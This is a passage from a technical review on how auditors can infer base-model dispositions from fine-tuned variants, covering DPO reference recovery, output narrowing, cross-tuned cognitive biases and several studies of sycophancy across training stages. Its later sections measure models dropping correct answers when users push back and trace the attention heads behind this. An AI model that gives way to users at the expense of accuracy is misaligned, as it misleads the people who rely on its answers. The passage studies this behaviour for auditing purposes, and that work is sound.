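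Small differences in reward also affect the estimate, especially when the penalties are close. If the second reward differs between A and B by −1.1 instead of −1, the estimate rises from 60 to 65 per cent when β₂ = 0.5, and from 60 to 80 per cent when β₂ = 0.9.

If the developer disclosed the reward and β, one variant would be enough, because the auditor could subtract *r*/β from its log probabilities. Developers may also have suitable pairs that they never release. Liu and colleagues write that β is usually chosen by training several models with different penalties. An auditor with the developer's cooperation could ask for one of these as the second model.

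### The reference is usually already fine-tuned

Even a perfect calculation recovers only π₀, the last checkpoint the two aligned models share. Recovery from weights has the same limit. This checkpoint is usually a supervised fine-tuned model. Rafailov and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe such a model as the reference, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also describes this as typical.

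How much this matters depends on what supervised fine-tuning changed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied changes in output diversity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The figures below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

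| Variant | Change by end of supervised stage | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

For Think, undoing DPO perfectly would recover a reference model with 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, the same as the finished Think model. For Instruct, it would recover one with 62 per cent. The Allen Institute made Instruct's reference by further training Think's supervised checkpoint, so the two variants have different DPO references and an auditor couldn't use them as a pair.

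The formula doesn't describe the last stage of either variant, because the Allen Institute used no KL penalty there. The RL-Zero variants are closer to what an auditor wants because they started from the base itself and kept 93 per cent of its diversity on average. But they were trained for different kinds of task, such as mathematics, code and following instructions, so they don't share a reward.

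### Whether trained models match the formula

The formula describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on writing positive film reviews. At the same distance from the reference, PPO earned less reward than DPO, even when it had access to the true reward. The best possible solution has the highest reward for its distance, so the PPO models must have fallen short of it.

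The stated β may also be misleading. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen distance from the reference. If training stopped early for both variants, the ratio of their published penalties might be a poor guide to how far each had moved.

Rare responses are another source of error. The ideal solution multiplies a response's probability by the same factor however rarely the reference produces it. In practice, a model has to produce a response during training before that response can be rewarded. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5 per cent, eventually learned to produce it, but Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, did not. If only one variant happened to produce a response during training,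 the auditor would be assuming that both had the same reward when in effect their rewards differed.

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well the formula predicts other variants. They aligned a summarisation model with β = 0.1, calculated its behaviour for values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained real models at those values for comparison. A judge model, PaLM 2, gave the calculated and trained versions similar ratings across this range. The versions agreed less closely on how often they assigned a higher probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected, and this gap widened as β fell further below 0.1.

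The second test is more relevant to an auditor, who needs the probabilities to be right. Penalties below 0.1 also required extrapolating beyond the two models that Liu and colleagues had combined. The auditor's calculation always requires such extrapolation, because the reference lies beyond the less strongly aligned variant. In the two-answer example, the calculation gives that variant a weight of 2 and the other a weight of −1.

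The Zephyr-7B chat models would make a good test of this calculation. The developers trained the original using DPO with β = 0.1 and published its supervised reference. Liu and colleagues trained another version with β = 0.2, which scored 7.23 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 7.37 for the original. They were looking for a good value for β, so they didn't try to calculate the reference from the two versions. Anyone who did could check the result against the published reference.

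### How far instruction tuning narrows the output

An error in β matters more the further training moves the model from its reference. When the auditor mistook 0.5 for 0.6 in the example, the error in log-odds was half of the one-unit shift that training had caused in variant 1. Real shifts can be much larger because instruction tuning often concentrates probability on a few answers.

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, asking each for a random number from 1 to 30. Every tuned model chose less evenly than its base. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, the probability of choosing 17 rose from about 3 per cent to 99.96 per cent, a shift of about 11 in log-odds. If penalised training had shifted the weaker variant that much, the same mistake about β would make the estimated odds wrong by a factor of almost 300.

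The tuned model's favourite number doesn't reveal the base's favourite either. Three of the tuned models favoured 15, but their bases had favoured 30, 17 and 15, so an auditor with only one of these tuned models would have little evidence of its base's favourite.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models can answer at random in stated proportions, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. The table gives the average total variation distance between the requested and actual proportions over five tasks, with 200 answers for each.

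| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The Mistral gap is 0.26 rather than 0.25 because of rounding. Mistral says it post-trained this model with supervised learning and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the penalised-reward formula can't explain the model's narrowing. In OLMo 2 7B, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining, mostly on code, had no such effect on Qwen2.5, which scored 0.168 afterwards.

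Other measures show narrowing too. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that instruction tuning reduced the effective number of choices for the next token in all 12 of its comparisons. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that stories from tuned models varied much less in features such as setting and genre than stories from base models. Stories from larger tuned models usually varied less than those from smaller ones.

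An auditor can't estimate log-odds by counting answers when one answer is so likely that the other never appears. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70 to 30 split between A and B, it chose A in all 200 trials. It had understood the request, since it could describe the proportions accurately when asked. Its logits showed that A was over two million times as likely as B.

### Scaling the change from base to tuned

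In their main comparison, Jang and colleagues gave the base and tuned models different prompts, because base models need a few worked examples before they will answer. In another experiment, they kept the prompt fixed and varied only the weights. They subtracted the base weights from the tuned weights, multiplied the difference by a number α, and added the result back to the base. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the tuning by a quarter.

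| α | OLMo 2, base to supervised | Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The distance from the requested proportions rises almost continuously. The average probability of the most likely answer also rises from one end of the table to the other, from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. This is good evidence that the change in weights causes the narrowing, since nothing else differed.

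An auditor can't reliably trace the same path backwards from the tuned end, because the researchers needed the base weights to construct it and a few points near the tuned end don't reliably show where it starts. A straight line through the last two values for Qwen2.5 gives 0.219 for the base, close to the true 0.198. For OLMo 2, the same method gives −0.055, which is impossible for a distance. The values at 0.75 and 1 give estimates of 0.139 for Qwen2.5 and 0.145 for OLMo 2, both well below the true figures. The log-odds in the penalised-reward formula lie on a straight line when plotted against 1/β, but a score calculated from them, such as this distance, generally doesn't.

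## Cognitive biases when instruction data are swapped between models

Researchers who have the base models can ask whether a tendency in the released models came from pretraining or from post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to answer this for cognitive biases by training two base models on each other's instruction data. Psychologists first described these systematic errors of judgement in people, but language models make them too. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases and found biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of instances.

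### Two base models and two recipes

Suppose researchers train base models A and B with each of two recipes, then measure how often the four resulting models show some bias.

| | Recipe 1 (%) | Recipe 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 20 | 30 |
| Base B | 40 | 50 |

The models built on B score 20 points higher than those built on A under either recipe. Recipe 2 gives scores 10 points higher than recipe 1 on either base. With all four cells, the researchers can separate the effect of the base from the effect of the recipe.

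They still can't work out either base model's score. The observed scores would be the same if the bases scored 5 and 25 and the recipes added 15 and 25 points, or if the bases scored 40 and 60 and the recipes subtracted 20 and 10. The shared shift is again the problem, and it can be large. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base to have different traits. A single direction common to all of them made up about half of each model's change in internal activity.

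Even the 20-point gap may not exist between the bases themselves. The table would look the same if both bases scored 35, recipe 1 lowered A by 15 points and raised B by 5, and recipe 2 lowered A by 5 and raised B by 15. The two bases would then have the same expressed disposition and differ only in how they respond to training, which is a latent difference.

An auditor of commercial models usually has only two of the four cells, because each company uses its own recipe on its own base. With only A trained with recipe 1 (score 20) and B trained with recipe 2 (score 50), the auditor can't tell whether the 30-point gap comes from the bases, the recipes, or both. The bases could even differ by 40 points, with the recipes reducing the gap by 10. To fill the missing cells, the auditor would need the base models, since the released models already include their companies' post-training.

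### How the experiment worked

Itzhak and colleagues started with two existing fine-tuned models. The Allen Institute had fine-tuned OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations between users and assistants. Google had fine-tuned T5-11B on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers chose these models because their training data and recipes are public, and because fine-tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions.

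They then trained the two missing combinations, OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They also repeated the two original combinations. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their versions of the original combinations achieved at least 85 per cent of the original models' improvement over the base models.

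The researchers measured 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which has 1,000 tests per bias, set in workplace scenarios. Each test asks a question in a neutral control version and in a treatment version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, the control asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The treatment first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent. If *a*₁ is the answer to the control and *a*₂ the answer to the treatment, the score is

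*k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂),

where *k* is 1 or −1, whichever makes the human-like direction positive. A model that answers 60 per cent in the control and 75 per cent in the treatment scores 0.20. Scores run from −1 to 1.

The other two biases came from *Instructed to Bias*, an earlier study by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023). One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure prize over a risky one that is worth more on average. The other is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The "belief-valid" score is the share of logically valid arguments that a model accepts when they have believable conclusions about real things, minus the share it accepts when they are about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". A model that accepts 90 per cent of the first kind and 70 per cent of the second also scores 0.20.

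### How closely the biases followed the base model

Scores varied noticeably with the random seed. OLMo's scores for status-quo bias after training on Tulu-2 were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so one run showed the opposite bias to the other two. Averaging the three seeds removes some of this noise. The averages correlated with the original fine-tuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, which means they account for only about a quarter and a third of the variation in those scores, respectively. Itzhak and colleagues nonetheless consider the original patterns largely preserved.

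Seed noise doesn't explain all of the mismatch. On the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns, the original OLMo model scored −0.01, while the three new runs scored −0.49, −0.49 and −0.66. The original T5 model had a belief-valid score of 0.50, while the new runs scored between 0.09 and 0.11. The low-rank training, the smaller Flan sample or some other change to the recipe must have mattered, so the results apply less directly to the released models than to the new versions.

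To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers listed each model's 32 scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in several ways. They judged each grouping partly by its silhouette score. For one model, this is

(*d*₂ − *d*₁) / max(*d*₁, *d*₂),

where *d*₁ is its average distance from the other models in its group and *d*₂ is its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette score of a grouping is the average over all models. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with 6,000 scores from individual scenarios, and again with six models that other groups had made from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

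| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Llama-2 and Mistral, scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model produces tighter clusters than grouping them by instruction data in every comparison, but all the effects are small. On the 32 bias scores, models with the same base were 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were 4 per cent closer.

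K-means is an algorithm that groups the models by similarity, without using information about how they were made. Itzhak and colleagues emphasise that grouping by base does better than K-means, although the two silhouette scores tie on the 32 biases. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because K-means is designed to minimise the spread within groups. The grouping by base had less spread, so the typical K-means run had failed to find a better solution.

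An analysis of variance on the averages in the paper's appendix, covering the four combinations and all 32 biases, attributes about 45 per cent of the variation to the base model and 30 per cent to the instruction data. The remaining quarter depends on which base was paired with which data. Seed noise adds the same amount of variation to each of these three parts, and subtracting an estimate of it raises the base model's share to about 55 per cent. The base model therefore has the largest influence, but the instruction data do more than the "minor" adjusting that the paper describes.

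Individual biases differ a great deal, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief-valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, where wording changes a decision, and the belief-valid score both follow the base model. Loss aversion follows the instruction data. For the halo effect, where one good trait colours the whole judgement, the two base models differ by 0.31 after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 but hardly at all after fine-tuning on Flan.

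The framing effect also shows how missing cells can mislead an auditor. When both bases have the same instruction data, OLMo scores much higher than T5, with all six of its runs above all six of T5's. An auditor who had only the original OLMo and T5 models, which score 0.35 and 0.44, might conclude instead that T5's pretraining produced slightly more of this bias.

### How far two pairs of bases can support the claim

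The experiment's 12 new models come from only two base models, OLMo and T5. Extra seeds make the comparison between these two more precise, but they provide no evidence about other base models. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and training objective, as well as in pretraining data. OLMo has 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token, while T5 has 11 billion and learned to fill gaps in text. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the pretraining data.

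The Llama-2 and Mistral models help here because their bases have the same size and similar architectures. The models were also fully fine-tuned, without LoRA. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a random division would be right 10 per cent of the time. Even a perfect result therefore couldn't reach the paper's 5 per cent significance threshold. The paper doesn't report significance for this test.

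The relative importance of pretraining and instruction data also depends on how different the chosen datasets are. Tulu-2 includes examples from both Flan and ShareGPT, the other datasets in the two comparisons. This overlap probably made the instruction data look less important. Instruction data from two companies with very different aims for their assistants might have a larger effect, especially if the companies also used preference training and reinforcement learning, which the main experiment left out. Some conversational traits seem to depend mainly on those later stages.

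### Biases that the base models did not show

Itzhak and colleagues also give the base models' scores for three biases, alongside those of the original fine-tuned models. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero.

| Model and bias | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13* |
| OLMo, belief-valid | 0.04 | −0.32* |
| OLMo, belief-invalid | 0.00 | 0.53* |
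| T5, certainty effect | 0.09* | 0.17* |
| T5, belief-valid | −0.03 | 0.50* |
| T5, belief-invalid | 0.03 | 0.39* |

Belief-invalid is the equivalent score for rejecting invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable. Five of the six base scores are close to zero, but all six scores after fine-tuning differ significantly from zero.

The belief-valid result is the most important in the study for an auditor. The score follows the base model in the cross-tuning experiment, so it depends on something that already differed before fine-tuning. An auditor with both OLMo variants, at −0.20 and −0.23, might reasonably estimate a base score of about −0.2, but the actual score is 0.04. The auditor would also get the difference between the bases wrong, because T5's variants score about 0.3 higher than OLMo's with either dataset, whereas the T5 base scores 0.07 lower than the OLMo base. This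 is close to the example in which both bases score 35 and training moves them apart.

The variants can therefore reveal a latent disposition and still mislead an auditor about the expressed one. They are a better guide than the base model's own score to how another company's fine-tuning of OLMo would turn out, but a poor guide to what the base model would do on this test.

Itzhak and colleagues interpret the results as showing a "latent bias" that forms in pretraining and is, as they write on the study's website, "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". Their causal diagram partly assumes this. They have pretraining act mainly on the latent bias because base models show less bias, and they assume that random seeds affect only the observed bias. But low base scores are equally compatible with no bias having formed yet. OLMo and T5 could have learned different habits from the same examples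 because of their architectures or how well they already understood logic. The cross-tuning results can't distinguish this from a bias that was present but hidden, which would require finding signs of the bias in the base model itself.

### Whether the base models could take the test

Near-zero scores might also mean that the base models didn't understand the questions. A model that calls every argument valid, or one that guesses, has a belief-valid score of zero. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25 per cent of answers right, the OLMo base scored 28.6 and the T5 base 23.0.

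In the 2023 study that first reported T5's base scores, base models tended to respond to a question with more questions, so Itzhak and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. They also corrected for how probable each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone. This method always produces a choice, but the choice may have little to do with the question. On a test about choosing between products, the GPT-3 base model almost always picked the last option.

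The researchers then showed the base models a few unrelated examples of the format, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 its instruction-tuned version scored without examples. Mistral's base model already had this bias, but the original prompt had not brought it out.

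Other studies have also had trouble testing base models. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B produced usable answers to only 19 of 120 items, probably because it couldn't follow the format. *MindShift* (2025) gave models a personality test and found that those without instruction tuning had similar profiles, clearly separate from those of their tuned versions. The base models may have had similar personalities, or they may all have mishandled the questionnaire in the same way.

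Two papers by overlapping teams show how much the format can matter. Both tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example "I think the answer is B". In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues gave base and instruction-tuned models identical prompts. The Llama 3.1 8B base model abandoned the correct answer on 11 questions, and the tuned version on about 5,950. Three of the other four base models also rarely did so, and the paper concludes that alignment tuning largely creates this tendency.

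In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) argued in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that such comparisons mislead. Four of the six base models they tested rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so they had few right answers to abandon. When the questions were in plain text, which both base and tuned models can read, the base models often gave in. On questions that both versions could answer, tuning made models in four of the six families significantly less likely to give in. Post-training can therefore appear to create or reduce the same disposition, depending on the kind of prompt.

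The October paper also has evidence from inside the models that the weakness exists before post-training. It traces much of the weakness to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In three tuned models, setting eight of these heads to the values they have without the hint reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the changed answers. Gupta and colleagues then copied the base model's weights for the main heads into tuned models. This barely changed how often the tuned models gave in, so the behaviour apparently didn't depend on post-training changes to those weights.

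The behaviour also took very little training to bring out. The team fine-tuned the Llama base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, and in the chat format it then gave in at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question had part of the same effect without any training. These results are much better evidence of a latent disposition than a near-zero base score followed by a high one. But they come from multiple-choice questions, and the same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. Itzhak and colleagues did not run a comparable test for belief bias, so its latent form in OLMo is still an inference.

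### Crossed experiments with other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the cross-tuning experiment on OLMo and T5, but later studies have used similar designs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while one built on Llama favoured "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same data.

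The researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings. The Llama versions consistently preferred words about personal achievement, and the Gemma versions preferred words about relationships. With 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, reducing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

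Here the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama did show the difference, giving the same two groups of words different probabilities in the same direction as the reward models. This may be partly because the test suits a base model. Pretraining teaches a model to choose likely next words, whereas judging whether an argument is valid requires it to recognise a task. An auditor might therefore expect variants to be a better guide to a base model's word preferences than to its reasoning biases, although two sets of experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

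Christian and colleagues needed to check the pretrained models because they had started their own training from instruction-tuned versions. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also started from such versions, but did no equivalent check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets with two algorithms, then measured how the models balanced honesty and kindness when commenting on someone's cake or poem. Qwen put more weight on being informative under every combination, and the model mattered more than the dataset or algorithm.

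Murthy and colleagues attribute this to the base model and its pretraining data. But Qwen and Llama had already been through their own companies' post-training, so the last checkpoint shared by each family's variants was an instruction-tuned model. The researchers tested every combination of model and added training, but they had no Qwen base with Meta's instruction tuning, or the reverse. The lasting difference could therefore come from the companies' pretraining or their post-training.

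### Guessing the base model's preference from one variant

An auditor who can't fill the missing cells may still be able to tell which of a variant's habits are more likely to come from the base. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked for signs of this in Olmo 3 7B, using 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random butterfly or number. They asked each question 30 times, then placed it in 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. Their "depth" score is the share of direct answers that gave the model's favourite, multiplied by the share of reworded questions that got the same answer, so it is high only if the preference is strong and survives rewording.

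After supervised fine-tuning, the model always chose the monarch butterfly when asked directly, and chose it in 93 per cent of the reworded versions. The monarch was also the base model's favourite. When asked for a random number, the fine-tuned model chose 42 in 73 per cent of direct trials but 13 per cent of reworded ones. The base model had always chosen 1. Across questions on which the fine-tuned model had a strong favourite, that favourite matched the base model's 62.3 per cent of the time when depth was above 0.8, and 20.7 per cent when depth was 0.1 or less.

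Rewording the questions requires only the released model, so an outside auditor could use the same test. The test would still be wrong about the base's favourite more than a third of the time, even for the deepest preferences. Even when the favourite matches, the base may choose it at a different rate, because fine-tuning often narrows a model's answers. Vo and colleagues tested this relationship on harmless choices in a single model family. An auditor would need to check it on other families with public bases before relying on it to assess flattery or deception.

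## Sycophancy and conversational behaviour traced through training

Sycophancy is a tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers disagree about when models acquire it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, cite studies that variously trace it to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured clustered loosely by pretraining, but they had base-model scores for only a few of those biases. Several teams have now tested public base models for sycophancy alongside their fine-tuned variants, so researchers can guess a base model's behaviour from its variants and then check the guess.

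### Measuring how easily a model gives way

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each the sequence of checkpoints leading to one released model.

Each trial starts with a short story, such as one about someone who bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first answer so that it is the same for every checkpoint, and they run each story once with each verdict. The user then replies, and the researchers measure the probability the model gives to each of the two possible second verdicts.

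Some replies state an opinion, some only challenge the answer ("Are you sure?"), and a neutral one applies no pressure. The neutral reply matters because models also change their verdicts for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so 46 per cent of the time. Huang and Cai therefore define

capitulation = rate of changed verdicts under pressure − rate after the neutral reply.

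The Olmo 3 7B base scores 54 percentage points when the user states the opposite opinion. A second measure, deference, compares the same trial when the user says "wrong" and when the user says "acceptable". Switching the user's opinion changed this base's probability of a "wrong" verdict by an average of 84 points.

### Guessing how much the base gives way

Across 29 lineages, capitulation on the moral stories rose or fell by a median of 11 points between the base and the released model, so an auditor who assumed no change would typically have been wrong by about that much. An error of that size matters less for Olmo 3 7B, whose base model scores 54, than for Apertus v1 8B, which scored 10 before post-training and 30 after it.

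Huang and Cai also used 240 factual claims with true or false verdicts. This data allows a better test because it covers several variants of each of four base models. The table shows capitulation to an opposing opinion, in percentage points. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama, and Hermes 3 is another company's.

| Base model | Variants | Average of variants | Actual base |
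|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3: 12, Meta Instruct: 22, Hermes 3: 25 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3: 13, Meta Instruct: 9, Hermes 3: 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct: 50, Think: 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Instruct: 29, Think: 33 | 31 | 35 |

An auditor who averaged the variants would correctly conclude that each Olmo base yields more than either Llama base. But the auditor would also conclude that the smaller Llama base yields more than the larger one, when the opposite is true, and would estimate the gap between the Olmo bases at 28 points instead of 4.

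Correcting for a shift measured on a related model would make the estimate of the base score less accurate. All three Llama variants score higher than their base at 8B but lower at 70B. The average shift at 8B is about +14 points, and subtracting it from the 70B variants' scores gives an estimated base score of about −1, while the actual score is 20.

Some of a base model's score may also come from midtraining. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation on the moral stories rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when instruction data was added. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at the first checkpoint Huang and Cai tested, whereas most of Apertus's increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Testing only the released models would not show these differences in timing.

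### Which questions a model gives way on

Two variants of one base model can also change their answers on different questions when given an opposing opinion. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3 8B's chance of changing its verdict from 12 to 94 per cent, but raised the chance for Meta's Instruct model only from 49 to 60 per cent.

Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of responses predicts the released model's. They first predicted the effect of pressure on each question from the verdicts that the earlier checkpoint gave without pressure. They then added that checkpoint's own response to pressure and calculated

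I = 1 − (prediction error with the pressure data) / (prediction error without them)

on questions they had left out of the fitting. I is 0 if the pressure data add nothing and 1 if they remove all the remaining error. The table gives I as a percentage for the moral stories. "Another variant" is whichever variant of the same base, made by a different route, predicted best.

| Released model | Base | Another variant | Own supervised stage | Own DPO stage |
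|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 15 | 11 | 46 | 92 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 9 | 14 | 92 | 93 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 4 | 17 | 41 | 93 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 14 | 21 | 90 | 94 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3 | 19 | 44 | 85 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1 | 44 | 69 | 98 |

The base model's response to pressure barely predicts which questions pressure will shift the released model's answers on. Its verdicts without pressure are better predictors, and in some pretraining checkpoints they alone accounted for 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in the released model's pattern. Most of the remaining variation arose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

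Huang and Cai predict a released model's behaviour from its base, whereas an auditor has to infer the base's behaviour from the release, but the link between the two is too weak to be much use for either task. An auditor who found the questions on which Tülu 3 8B gives way would have no good reason to expect the Llama base to give way on the same ones.

One variant doesn't predict another very well either. The researchers listed the fifth of the questions on which pressure affected Tülu 3 70B most. A list made from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for a list made from another variant and the 20 per cent expected by chance.

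Olmo 3 7B's RL-Zero variants, which skipped supervised fine-tuning, are an exception. For these five models, the base's response to pressure removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the remaining error, measured over all 13 kinds of pressure. This fits the small weight changes Qi and colleagues measured after such training. It also means an auditor would learn much more about the base from such a variant than from an ordinary assistant.

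### An inherited mechanism with a new strength

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the components that make a model adopt a user's opinion. They selected science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user states a wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied the output of one attention head from the run without the opinion into the run with it. They measured the head's effect as the share of the gap between the two runs that the copying closes, where 1 means the model fully returns to its original preference.

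Two groups of heads had large effects. One group, in the later layers, retrieves whichever answer the model is about to give. The other, in earlier layers, matters only when the prompt contains an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest of these "opinion heads" reduced how often the model adopted the user's answer on the selected questions from 100 to 13.5 per cent.

The team then repeated the analysis on the Llama 3.1 8B base, where the layers and heads correspond one to one.

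| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, Instruct | 0.116 | 0.118 |

An auditor who had only the Instruct model would have correctly inferred that the base model contains a mechanism for adopting a stated opinion, and would have located most of its main heads. But if the auditor had assumed that these heads were equally strong in the base model, they would have overestimated the heads' effect by a factor of more than two, because post-training strengthened them.

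The factor of two is probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues picked the ten early heads by their effect in Instruct, which favours heads that happen to look strong there. A line fitted through all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, so a typical head gained about a third. The effects are also shares of the total shift within each model, so a smaller share in the base could mean that the opinion has less influence there, or that it has the same influence but acts through more routes.

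If post-training only strengthened these heads by a constant factor, the response to pressure would grow in proportion on every question, and the base's pattern would predict the released model's pattern well. In Huang and Cai's data, the Llama base's pattern removed only 3 per cent of the remaining error for Tülu 3 8B. That base gives way so little that its pattern may be mostly noise, but the Olmo 3 7B base gives way a great deal, and its pattern still removed only 9 to 15 per cent for the models trained from it. Post-training therefore seems to change which questions an opinion affects as well as how strongly, perhaps by changing how later layers use the signal. Combining the two studies this way is tentative because they used different tasks.

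The extra strength may not come from the heads' own weights either, since Gupta and colleagues' tuned models gave in about as often when the main heads used the base model's weights. If those are the same heads, post-training probably changed their inputs.

### Stated opinions and bare objections

Yao and colleagues found a similar division between inherited and acquired behaviour in 13 checkpoints from five lineages. They asked multiple-choice questions and separately measured two quantities, the lead and the push, which the rate of changed answers combines. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one. The push is how much a suggestion reduces the lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

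Suppose a base model prefers its original answer to a suggested one by a margin of 1, and the suggestion reduces that margin by 1.2. Its tuned version starts with a margin of 3, and the same suggestion reduces it by 2. Only the base model switches answers, although the suggestion influenced the tuned model more. Post-training generally made models firmer, so a released model that rarely changes its answers may still respond strongly to suggestions.

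Every base model responded to suggestions, and a professor's claim moved it further than an unreliable source's. In all five lineages, the sources had the same order of influence in the base as in its variants, so an auditor could have inferred that order correctly from the variants. Post-training did, however, change the size of the differences.

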